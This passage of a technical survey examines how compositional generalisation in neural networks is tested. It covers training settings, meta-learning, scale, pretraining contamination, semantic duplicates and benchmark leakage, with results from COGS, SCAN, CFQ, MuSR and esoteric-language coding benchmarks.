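1. **List the atoms and count them in training.** Remove test items with an atom that is missing, and score separately those whose atoms occur only once or twice.
2. **Look for equivalents.** Run the training and test combinations on the same 1,000 or so random inputs and compare the outputs. Where the items are sentences, compare the reference answers. Move equivalent items into a separate test set, and repeat the count with a loose and a strict threshold.
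3. **Compare positions and neighbours.** List everything that the test uses in a place where training never shows it. If the claim isn't about new positions, rebalance the split until these gaps are small.
4. **Measure atom and compound divergence.** Report them with the share of test compounds that are absent from training, and with the same figures for a random split of equal size.
5. **Compare lengths.** If the test items are longer, add a group of test items that match the training lengths.
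6. **Build at least three splits with different random seeds.** Choose the model's settings on a random split, check that the model does well there, and then report its score on each of the others.

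## Separating a model's limits from faults in the training and the test

Kim and Linzen's transformer averaged 35% on the new combinations in COGS. A year later, other researchers trained the same kind of network on the same data with different settings, and it averaged 81%. The 35% was accurate for the networks Kim and Linzen trained but a poor guide to what transformers can learn.

A network may fail because no setting of its weights would give the right answers, or because training did not find a setting that would. The benchmark may also be at fault, for example if the answers need symbols that never appear in training. To find the cause, researchers change one thing and keep the rest fixed. If a new training recipe removes the failure, the architecture was capable of the task. If several recipes fail, another may still work, so it is much harder to show that the architecture is the cause.

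### Training settings

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, suspected that the published transformer scores were low because researchers had copied the models' settings from machine translation. They retrained transformers on five benchmarks and made four main changes.

- **Training time.** Kim and Linzen had stopped training once the network stopped improving on validation data, which are examples held back to monitor training. Csordás and colleagues trained for a fixed, much longer time.
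- **Embedding scale.** A transformer adds a list of numbers for each word's position to the word's embedding. They shrank the position numbers so that the two lists were better balanced.
- **Relative positions.** In some versions, the network received the distance between two words instead of each word's place in the sequence.
- **Shared layers.** In some versions, every layer used the same weights, so an operation learned in one layer was available in all of them.

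| Test | Earlier published score | Standard transformer, retrained | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | 35% | 80% | 81% |
| PCFG SET, systematicity | 72% | 87% | 96% |
| PCFG SET, productivity | 50% | 65% | 85% |
| CFQ, long outputs | about 66% | 57% | 81% |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 19% | 20% | 20% |

On COGS, nearly all of the improvement came from the training recipe. Turning off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's own code raised accuracy to 65%. The original recipe was also sensitive to the random seed, and changing the seed from 1 to 2 gave a network that scored 2.5%. But none of the changes helped on CFQ's maximum-divergence splits, so those failures had some other cause.

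Relative position encodings helped most with long outputs. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on SCAN sequences of limited length and tested them on longer ones. When the limit was 26 actions, the network with shared layers scored 21% with ordinary position encodings and 100% with relative ones. The networks with ordinary encodings had learned to end their output at particular positions.

With the original limit of 22 actions, however, the best version scored only 20%. "Jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions, so it never appears in training, even as part of a longer command. Csordás and colleagues report that combinations missing for this reason account for 80% of the test set. SCAN's length split is therefore largely a test of new combinations, and a low score on it doesn't show that a network has trouble with length.

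### Why i.i.d. validation picks the wrong checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. Researchers usually keep the one that does best on i.i.d. validation data, but on these benchmarks nearly every reasonable network soon reaches about 100% on that data, and researchers can then no longer use the score to choose between checkpoints. On COGS, networks with three different embedding scales all ended with 100% validation accuracy, while their accuracy on new combinations ranged from 62% to 80%.

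Early stopping makes this worse because it always keeps the earlier of two equally good checkpoints. Kim and Linzen checked the network every 500 training steps and stopped after five checks without improvement. In some of the runs by Csordás and colleagues, accuracy on new combinations was still rising when this rule would have stopped training, and it later more than doubled.

Validation data with new combinations would help only if researchers use it to measure accuracy rather than loss. Training reduces loss, which is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. On CFQ and COGS, loss and accuracy on new combinations rose together. Suppose a test has two items, and the network first gives their right answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, with a wrong answer more probable each time. Its accuracy is 0% and its average loss, the mean of −ln p, is 1.61. If the probabilities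 change to 0.9 and 0.001, accuracy rises to 50%, but loss also rises, to 3.51, because the second right answer now has a much lower probability. A researcher who chose the checkpoint with the lower loss would therefore keep the less accurate one.

If researchers choose a checkpoint by its test score, that score no longer measures performance on unseen material. The 81% on COGS partly has this problem, because Csordás and colleagues had no alternative to studying their settings on the generalisation set itself. They recommend that benchmarks include a separate validation set of new combinations and a harder test set. For example, researchers studying nesting could validate on depths three to five and test on greater depths. Where no such validation set exists, fixing the training time in advance is safest.

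### Faults in the output format

The improved recipe did not solve the structural cases in COGS. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) reports that the network that scored 81% overall got 95% on the lexical cases and 0% on all three structural ones. Wu and colleagues suspected that the format of the formulas was partly to blame, so they changed it without changing what the formulas mean.

COGS writes each variable as three symbols, "x", "_" and a number, although the number alone would be enough. Removing the other two raised a transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on sentences like "James rolled Paula", where "Paula" appears only on its own in the training set. The network had probably learned to produce "x" after a comma, even where a name belonged, because "x" follows a comma 44,846 times in the training formulas, while "Emma", the most common name, does so only 4,279 times.

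Wu and colleagues then looked at the sentences with deeper nesting, whose formulas need position numbers that never appear in training. They joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the variables, which added long sequences and high numbers but no deeper nesting. Accuracy on deeper nesting rose far above the best published results, which were 25% for clauses and 35% for prepositional phrases. Most of the earlier failure therefore came from unfamiliar lengths and numbers. This supports Moisio and colleagues' view of the depth cases over Kim and Linzen's.

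Accuracy improved less on sentences with subjects like "the cake on the table". The researchers moved some objects of this form to the front of the sentence, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lended", so that the network saw these phrases with low position numbers but still never as subjects. The transformer's accuracy rose from 0% to 18.6%, which suggests that the numbering had been one obstacle but did not account for most of the failure.

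For their revised benchmark, also called ReCOGS, Wu and colleagues numbered the variables randomly and accepted any answer with the right meaning, whatever its numbering or order. Networks now scored above zero on every case, though a transformer still got only 4.5% on the subject phrases. When they restored the position-based numbers, accuracy rose considerably. The original numbering had thus made some parts of COGS easier and others nearly impossible.

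A new format can also raise scores by removing part of the task. An earlier proposal dropped variables from COGS, and models did much better on it. But its formula for "A zebra needs to walk" mentions a zebra twice without indicating that both mentions refer to the same animal, so models no longer had to work out that connection. Preprocessing raises a similar problem. Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, replaced words in SCAN commands with numbered slots before training, and an ordinary transformer then scored 47.8% on the "jump" split. Part of that score comes from the program that fills the slots, because it treats "jump" like any other verb.

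### Practising on many small languages

The training examples can also be the problem. An ordinary SCAN network learns one language in which "jump" always means the same thing, so it gets no practice at using a newly defined word. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) gave a transformer this practice. Their method is a form of meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks to get better at learning new ones.

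Each task, called an episode, is a tiny artificial language. Four of its words stand for coloured circles and three are functions. If "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "repeat the preceding circle three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. The network receives 14 study examples and a query as one input, and has to write out the circles for the query. Training adjusts the weights according to its answer.

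The next episode assigns new meanings to the words, so memorising that "dax" means red doesn't help. To do well across 100,000 episodes, the network has to work out each word's meaning from the study examples and combine the meanings. The weights stay fixed during testing, so the network can learn a new language only from its input.

Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people, who could see the study examples while answering ten queries.

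| Measure | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer is longer than any study example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that give one circle per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The human scores show that 100% is the wrong standard for a claim of human-like ability. These scores come from attentive people, since the researchers excluded five of the 30 participants for missing easy checks. They also excluded 13% of the remaining answers because the person had not mastered the study examples.

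The close match in accuracy is partly by design, because Lake and Baroni paired about 20% of the training queries with typical human errors, a share they chose to fit the human results. The network's figures also come from sampling its answers according to their probabilities. When the best network gave only its most probable answer, it got every query right. A transformer of the same design, trained in the ordinary way on the 14 study examples, scored 0% in all ten runs. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because only the training changed.

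The method also worked on older benchmarks when the researchers shuffled the meanings of words between episodes. The error rate was 0.22% on SCAN's "jump" split, compared with 99.27% under ordinary training, and 0.87% on the lexical cases of COGS, compared with 6.08%. But the network got everything wrong on SCAN's length split and on the structural cases of COGS, because shuffling word meanings does not prepare it for them.

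### The objection that the training teaches the test

One objection is that the network practised 100,000 times on the same kind of problem as in the test. Lake and Baroni partly accept this, writing that a query may be out of distribution relative to its study examples, but that the method works only when the whole episode resembles the training episodes.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a set of functions that had already occurred together in training, if one ignores which word or colour went with which meaning. A model could therefore score well on those episodes by recognising a familiar set and matching the new words to it. The objection is weaker for the language in the human comparison, because Lake and Baroni had excluded it from training under any renaming of words and colours. *Compositional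 learning of functions in humans and machines* (2024) describes a stricter design, in which the researchers withheld from training every individual function that the human participants would meet.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) further tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained without human errors. They kept the study examples from the human comparison and generated 100 new queries. The network answered 51 of these correctly under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 under none. On one query, its accuracy was 62% when the word it had seen only on its own meant green and 16% when that word meant yellow, although the colours are arbitrary.

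They also varied the number of repetitions in the function that repeats a circle three times. The network could learn to repeat it two to eight times, the range in its training, but not once or nine times. Failing at nine might be a problem with length, since no function in training produced more than eight circles. But when Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained the network without any functions that produce four circles, it could not reliably learn to repeat a circle four times. Length can't explain that failure, because the training still included shorter and longer repetitions. They did not run these tests on people, so the comparison with humans remains open, but it would be surprising if people who could repeat something three or five times could not manage four.

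An ordinary transformer trained with meta-learning can combine newly defined words, so the failures on SCAN's "jump" split were not caused by a limit of the architecture. The network still may not have acquired a general ability to combine parts.

### A small specialist against general models

The same caution applies when a specially trained network beats much larger general ones. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to pictures on a 10-by-10 grid. In one episode, L-shaped objects might move down a cell, green objects might flip, and objects near a grey one might grow. The study examples show these changes alone and in pairs, and the model must then apply all three at once to the query. In an easier version of the task, the model first sees three examples of the full combination.

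| Model | Full combination shown | Only single changes and pairs shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning setting | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| Model specialised in grid puzzles, 8 billion weights | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| The same model, trained further on the study examples | not tested | 78.2% |
| Meta-learning network, 5.7 million weights | 99.9% | 78.3% |

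The small network had trained on 82,908 episodes of this task, while the three general models had only a prompt. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which design is better at combining parts. Newer models have also superseded the three general models, whose scores are therefore not evidence about the models of late 2026.

The results for the specialised model are more informative because they show that its low score was not due to its architecture or size. Further training on study examples, none of which showed a full combination, raised its accuracy from 0.7% to 78.2%.

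Mondorf and colleagues also varied the examples given to the small network. It averaged 86.7% over four splits. Without examples of single changes it still averaged 75.3%, but without examples of pairs it fell to 21.0%. It had mostly learned to get from pairs of changes to triples, which is a smaller step than combining three separate changes.

### Scale and coverage

These studies all used special training tasks or settings. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, tested whether a plain network would learn to combine parts if it simply had enough data and units. They used multilayer perceptrons, which pass numbers through successive layers and have no built-in way of representing parts.

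Each of their tasks combines up to K modules out of a set of M. With 16 modules, there are 560 ways to choose three and 8,008 ways to choose six. The number of tasks grows exponentially with K, so a network can't memorise them all for long. In the main experiments, each module is a grid of weights Θ, and a task is the function

f(x) = Ω ReLU(Σ zₖ Θₖ x)

The sum runs over the chosen modules, z sets how much each one counts, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final grid of weights that all tasks share. The network receives the input x and a description of the task, and must produce f(x).

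As the number of possible tasks grew, networks did better on tasks withheld from training, and the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the total. Larger networks also did better, even though they had more room to memorise. With some task descriptions, such as a few worked examples instead of a list of modules, networks had to be larger but still succeeded.

Redhardt and colleagues also proved that for any error ε above zero, some multilayer perceptron computes every task in such a family to within ε. The number of units it needs grows no faster than M/ε², where M is the number of modules. Failure therefore can't be explained by the architecture being unable to represent the solution without memorising every task. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the solution, so the experiments test whether it does.

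Success also depends on which tasks the training set covers. Every module has to appear in it, and no group of modules may appear only with one another. Suppose modules A, B and C occur only with one another, and so do D, E and F. Different families of tasks can then match on all the training tasks but differ on A combined with D, so the data don't determine the right answer, and a network's failure on that combination is due to how the tasks were split.

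Good coverage isn't always enough. Pruthi and colleagues' direct models scored 0% on new sequences of lookup tables, although training on a random 80% of the sequences should have covered the tables well. Redhardt and colleagues' modules are added together, whereas each lookup table works on the output of the one before. The networks and the number of tasks also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

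### The classic benchmarks in 2026

Reinforcement-learning post-training might remove failures that remain after supervised training. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compared the two methods on the older benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the reference answer symbol by symbol. For reinforcement learning, Fu and Liu started with a model already fine-tuned this way, had it write eight answers to each question, and rewarded each answer that exactly matched the reference.

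| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement | Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | Qwen 2.5 7B, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, template | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

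Reinforcement learning helped a little everywhere, but it seems mostly to have raised the probability of right answers the model could already produce. On SCAN's length split, the supervised Llama model got 11.0% of questions right with one sampled answer per question, and the reinforcement-trained model got 18.6%. With ten sampled answers per question, both models got at least one right on 23.8% of questions.

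The remaining failures are hard to interpret. On SCAN's length split, these models of 7 to 8 billion weights did about as well as the small transformers of Csordás and colleagues, which got 20%. We would expect roughly this result if models of any size fail on the combinations that the 22-action limit removes from training. Repeating the test with a limit of 26 would show whether length itself is still a problem. On COGS, a model that solved every lexical case and no structural one would score 86%. Fu and Liu report only total scores, all below 86%, so we can't tell whether the models solved any structural cases. On CFQ, the scores are about four times those of transformers trained from scratch, so the old failures were not a limit of all transformers. Pretraining probably explains the improvement, but CFQ has been public since 2019 and may be in the pretraining text.

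The best systems on SLOG, a test of structural generalisation, had relied on hand-written rules for combining words. Wei replaced these rules with a small learned component. A pretrained BERT first encodes the sentence, and the system reduces each content word to one of 32 codes. A network of about 81,000 weights then repeatedly updates each word's state from its own state and those of its two neighbours, until the states settle on the sentence's grammatical structure. The system scored 67.3% overall, close to AM-Parser's 70.8%, and 100% on 11 of the 17 cases.

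The training targets still depend on hand-written knowledge. Wei chose 24 grammatical types and the rules for merging them, and used these to produce the targets. The study shows that a network can learn to apply such rules, even to deeper nesting than it was trained on, but not that it would discover them from sentences and formulas alone.

The system's 5,539 failures all fall into two groups. In 1,953, the subject is a phrase like "the cake on the table". The other 3,586 are questions about something other than the subject, such as "What did the cat on a table see?". Wei attributes both groups to gaps in the training data. SLOG's training sentences never put a phrase like "the cake on the table" before the main verb, so this explanation is convincing for the first group. It is doubtful for the questions, because the training set Li and colleagues describe includes some about objects, such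 as "What did Emma see?".

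## Testing a pretrained model whose training data is unknown

Usually, only the developer of a web-scale language model can search its pretraining text, so outside testers can't check which combinations are new to the model.

COGS, for example, never uses "hedgehog" as an object in its training set. Researchers often fine-tune T5, a pretrained model from Google, on COGS, but T5's pretraining text, a collection of web pages called C4, almost certainly contains sentences about people seeing or feeding hedgehogs. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, point out that pretraining breaks the test because the pretraining text probably includes the word as an object, and because it includes the word in far more sentences than the single training example that COGS allows.

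COGS is meant to test whether a model that knows "X saw Y" can handle "Y saw X" without any evidence of the latter. If a model has already seen "hedgehog" as an object in pretraining, translating such a sentence into a COGS formula may still be new to it, because the pretraining text contains no COGS formulas. Kim and colleagues argue that this instead tests whether the model can adapt to a fine-tuning task that shows some words in only a few contexts. They compare COGS to the wug test, in which a child hears "This is a wug" and then has to name two of them. If the experimenter said "slug" instead, the child might just remember having heard "slugs".

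### Replacing the held-out words

Kim and colleagues restored the control by replacing the 21 held-out words in two ways. In one version, they used invented strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that the strings did not occur in C4. T5 processes such a string as a series of short pieces already in its vocabulary. In the other, they added new tokens (the units of text a model processes), each with its own embedding that pretraining had never adjusted.

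An unfamiliar word might be hard to process in any position, so they also tested the replaced words in the position where those words had appeared during training. They fine-tuned T5 five times for each version.

| Held-out words | Familiar position | New position | All 21 COGS cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English words | 97.3% | 96.3% | 83.3% |
| Invented strings (four kinds) | 70–78% | 74–80% | 64–69% |
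| New tokens, random embeddings | 79.3% | 36.8% | 32.3% |
| New tokens, average of existing embeddings | 37.9% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| New tokens, leftover unused embeddings | 40.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the original COGS score overstated T5's ability by 14 to 19 points with invented strings and about 51 points with new tokens. But the two drops in score have different causes. T5 handled invented strings no worse in new positions than in familiar ones, so that drop comes from trouble with the strings themselves and isn't evidence that T5 combines words badly. It did much worse with new tokens in new positions than in familiar ones, which is a failure to generalise. About 97% of its answers contained at least one new token, so it wasn't simply unable to write them.

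The new tokens may be an unfair test of a pretrained model. Pretraining adapts the whole network to one set of embeddings, so the network may not work well with an unfamiliar one. In an untrained network, all embeddings start out random, so a new one is no different from the rest. Consistent with this, a small T5 without any pretraining scored 74.9% with new tokens, while the fully pretrained version scored 27.9%. But the scores in between followed no steady trend, at 51.6% after 50 million tokens of pretraining, 78.7% after 100 million and 72.2% after a billion. The evidence that more pretraining does more harm therefore comes mostly from the fully pretrained model.

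Kim and colleagues recommend choosing replacements for the held-out words to suit the claim being tested. Invented strings resemble the new names and terms that appear in ordinary use. New tokens are relevant if a developer plans to add tokens to the model's vocabulary. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which replacing the held-out words sharply lowered the accuracy of pretrained models but not of models without pretraining.

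Exposure to the words can't fully explain why pretraining raises COGS scores. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, fine-tuned a model that had learned only to translate German into French. Its pretraining contained no English, yet it scored 83.4% on COGS, compared with 62.7% for the same design trained from scratch. A model pretrained mainly on computer code scored 82.6%, almost the same as T5. The pretrained models all scored just below the 86% available from the lexical cases alone.

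The results are less clear on SCAN's "jump" split, where T5 scored 93.6% and the code model 5.2%. That gap suggests that English text was important, but the German–French model reached 62.7%. Pretraining seems to teach something general about handling sequences as well as facts about particular words, and no single score separates their effects.

### Semantic duplicates

Pretraining text may also contain the test items themselves. Developers try to remove this contamination by deleting training text that shares long runs of words or characters with a test item. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied what these filters miss. They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if it is worded differently but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Semantic duplication resembles composition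 equivalence between sequences of functions.

One example comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. The test task is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contained a function that does this with different names and a different method. It shares almost no text with the test solution, but a model that has learned it has already learned what the test task requires.

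Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish all of its training data. They searched a random 1% of the pretraining text and all the data from later stages, about 260 gigabytes. For each test item, they used embeddings to find the closest passages and had a language model judge which ones were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP item and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

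They call these figures lower bounds, because they searched little of the pretraining text and the judge missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicate. But the judge also accepted false duplicates, which could inflate the figures. They examined up to 500 passages per test item, and in a hand-labelled sample the judge wrongly accepted as many as 5.5% of the non-duplicates. At that rate, nearly every item would appear to have a duplicate even if it had none. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, so the CodeForces figure depends heavily on how well that second check worked. The MBPP figure is more reliable, because about 40% of the closest passages were duplicates, far more than such errors could produce.

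Filters caught very few of the pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the published filtering methods for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, among others. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs, and all methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively. Exact copies also got through. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

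### How contamination turns a benchmark into an i.i.d. test

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues randomly split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. One of the benchmarks, MuSR, consists of reasoning problems set in short stories.

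| Duplicates used | Before | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
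| MBPP, semantic | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both halves, although the fine-tuning data contained duplicates of only one half. The other half was effectively the test set of a random split. Its items were new to the fine-tuned model but came from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, so the score had the same weakness as any i.i.d. score. Deleting every test item that has a duplicate would not fix such a benchmark, because fine-tuning also raises accuracy on the remaining items.

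Spiesberger and colleagues call the gain "shallow generalization" when it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. The evidence that it doesn't extend to related benchmarks is weak. The related benchmark for MuSR was TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scores about 28% and guessing scores about 24%. A test this hard for the model could easily miss a real improvement in reasoning. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, but its related benchmark, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions. The closest match was between MBPP and HumanEval, which are both sets of short Python tasks, and semantic duplicates of MBPP raised accuracy on HumanEval by almost 12 points. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge these problems and recommend using related benchmarks on which the model already scores well above chance.

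They also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate passages closest to the MuSR items, and accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that similarity of topic is not enough to raise it. However, Olmo 3's data contained nothing much like a MuSR problem, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a model needs duplicates or just practice on problems of the same type.

Fine-tuning almost entirely on duplicates is unrealistic, so a further experiment included them at an estimated natural rate. About 40% of the 0.1% of passages closest to a given MBPP item were duplicates of it, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. The experiment therefore replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 items was 11.4 points higher than without duplicates for Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B, and 9.9 points higher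 for Qwen3-8B.

Part of Olmo 3's gain came from a decline in the model trained without duplicates, whose accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The two Qwen models are better evidence because their accuracy rose without duplicates and rose further with them. The duplication rate is less certain. It comes from MBPP, whose simple tasks appear all over the web, whereas the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The experiment shows what happens to a benchmark as widely duplicated as MBPP, and harder or more unusual benchmarks may be much less affected.

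### Models that recite the test

Some models reproduce test items outright. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) describes a check for this in base models, which have been through pretraining but no later stages. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question, any answer options or context, and the reference answer, none of which appeared in its input.

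Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval in this way. It also reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark, and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. In one case it copied a misspelling of "example" from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, 0.8% of GSM8K and none of OpenBookQA.

The researchers then calculated an "Anti-Hack" score by marking every leaked item wrong but still counting it in the total. The averages cover 20 benchmarks.

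| Base model | Original average | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After the correction, ERNIE falls from first place to last. But the corrected score penalizes leakage rather than estimating ability, because it treats every leaked item as one the model could not have solved without the leak. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score drops from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the items had not leaked, so it answered about 86% of the unleaked items correctly. The same calculation gives about 97% on OpenBookQA.

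ERNIE may have been able to solve most of these problems anyway, or the items the check didn't flag may also have been in its training data. The researchers warn that finding no leaks doesn't prove the data is clean. The check can also raise false alarms. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, and a model that has seen one can predict the other, so the check flagged about 13% of it as leaked for all four models.

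Test material also seems to leak into models during later training stages. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses hidden tests to grade agents, which are models that carry out tasks step by step with tools. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output included a hidden grading rule on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. One task required a four-part harmony but didn't give vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges from the hidden test.

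### Fresh tests and invented rules

Testers of a closed model cannot fully know what is new to it, whichever method they use. The methods below are ordered from the weakest assurance to the strongest.

| Remedy | What it rules out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write new items like the old ones | Copies of the test items | The items are fresh only until they are published |
| Invent words or rules | Memories of those words or rules | Strange words can be hard for reasons unrelated to combination |
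| Use a very rare programming language | Extensive practice in that language | Some exposure is likely, and the language may be hard in itself |
| Choose a model with open training data | Whatever a search can find | Searches are expensive, and the model may be weaker than closed ones |
| Train a small model from scratch | All exposure that the tester did not choose | The result may not hold for large models |

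GSM1k, from 2024, is the best-known test of the first kind. It consists of new arithmetic problems written to match GSM8K, and some models did worse on them than on GSM8K, by up to 8%, as Sharma and Chopra (2026) recount in *EsoLang-Bench*. A gap like this is good evidence that a model had memorised some of the old items. The absence of a gap is less informative, because a model whose training data is full of similar problems will do well on old and new items alike, as Olmo 3 did on both halves of MuSR. A parallel test can therefore detect leaked items, but it is still an i.i.d. test.

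Changing what a familiar task requires is a harder test. MaxxBench, a recent benchmark, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones, and that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops could mean the models had overfitted to the original tasks, but only if the altered tasks are no harder. People who had seen neither version could settle whether they are harder by attempting both.

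Invented rules give more assurance, because the tester can search for them in advance. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes tests based on the rules of made-up languages. The researchers searched several large text collections for pieces of these rules and chose to test Olmo because anyone can inspect its data. They concede that complete assurance might require a custom-made model. A text search also can't find a semantic duplicate, such as a real language with the same rule. It is worth testing any invented words in familiar positions as well, a control that Kim and colleagues used.

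### Unfamiliar programming languages

Sharma and Chopra avoided inventing anything by using five existing "esoteric" programming languages, designed as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands that act on a row of memory cells. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in any direction. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Unlambda builds everything out of a few basic functions, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. All five can express any computation that Python can.

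The benchmark has 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and a solution counts only if it passes all six tests. The problems are the same in every language, so a model's results in Python show whether it can solve them at all. GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, had 684,596 projects tagged as Python when Sharma and Chopra checked, but 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge-98, 25 for Unlambda and 11 for Shakespeare. Developers also have no commercial reason to train models on these languages.

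The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model scored above 11.2% with any of five prompting methods, and none solved a problem beyond the easiest of four levels. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by 0.8 points on average. Sharma and Chopra took these results as evidence that models had trouble applying what they had learned to languages outside their training distribution.

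Within months, a follow-up from the same group got different results. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models as agents on four of the languages. An agent could edit files, run its programs any number of times, keep its work from one problem to the next and submit up to three solutions per problem. Two of the models appear in both studies.

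| Language | GPT-5.4, best prompting method | GPT-5.4 as agent | Kimi K2.5, best prompting method | Kimi K2.5 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

As an agent, GPT-5.4 failed only one of the 320 problems. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7%. The earlier low scores measured whether a model could write an unfamiliar language in at most a few attempts, and they poorly predicted what the same model could do with time and tools. Agents also did badly at first. On the March 2026 project page for *EsoLang-Bench*, the highest score in any one language is 13.8%, by the coding agent Codex on Brainfuck.

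The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate their Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly, so that Python could keep track of details like which memory cell held which number. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this on Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 of 80 problems solved to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4's 29 was still about six times its best score in the earlier study, so running programs and fixing errors helped a great deal even without the Python generators.

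Describing the Python strategy to weaker agents did little to help them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems when Sharma and colleagues gave it a written description, but it solved 64 when they gave it working helper code that contained no solutions. Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the code. The weaker agents' main difficulty was evidently building the tools, or in Haiku's case using them, rather than thinking of the strategy.

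These results support the claim that a strong agent can get programs working in a language it has had little practice with. They don't show that the model has learned to combine the parts of that language directly, since much of the success comes from turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. The distinction may not matter to someone who just needs working code, but a tester who wants to make a claim about the direct ability should use the version that forbids generated code.

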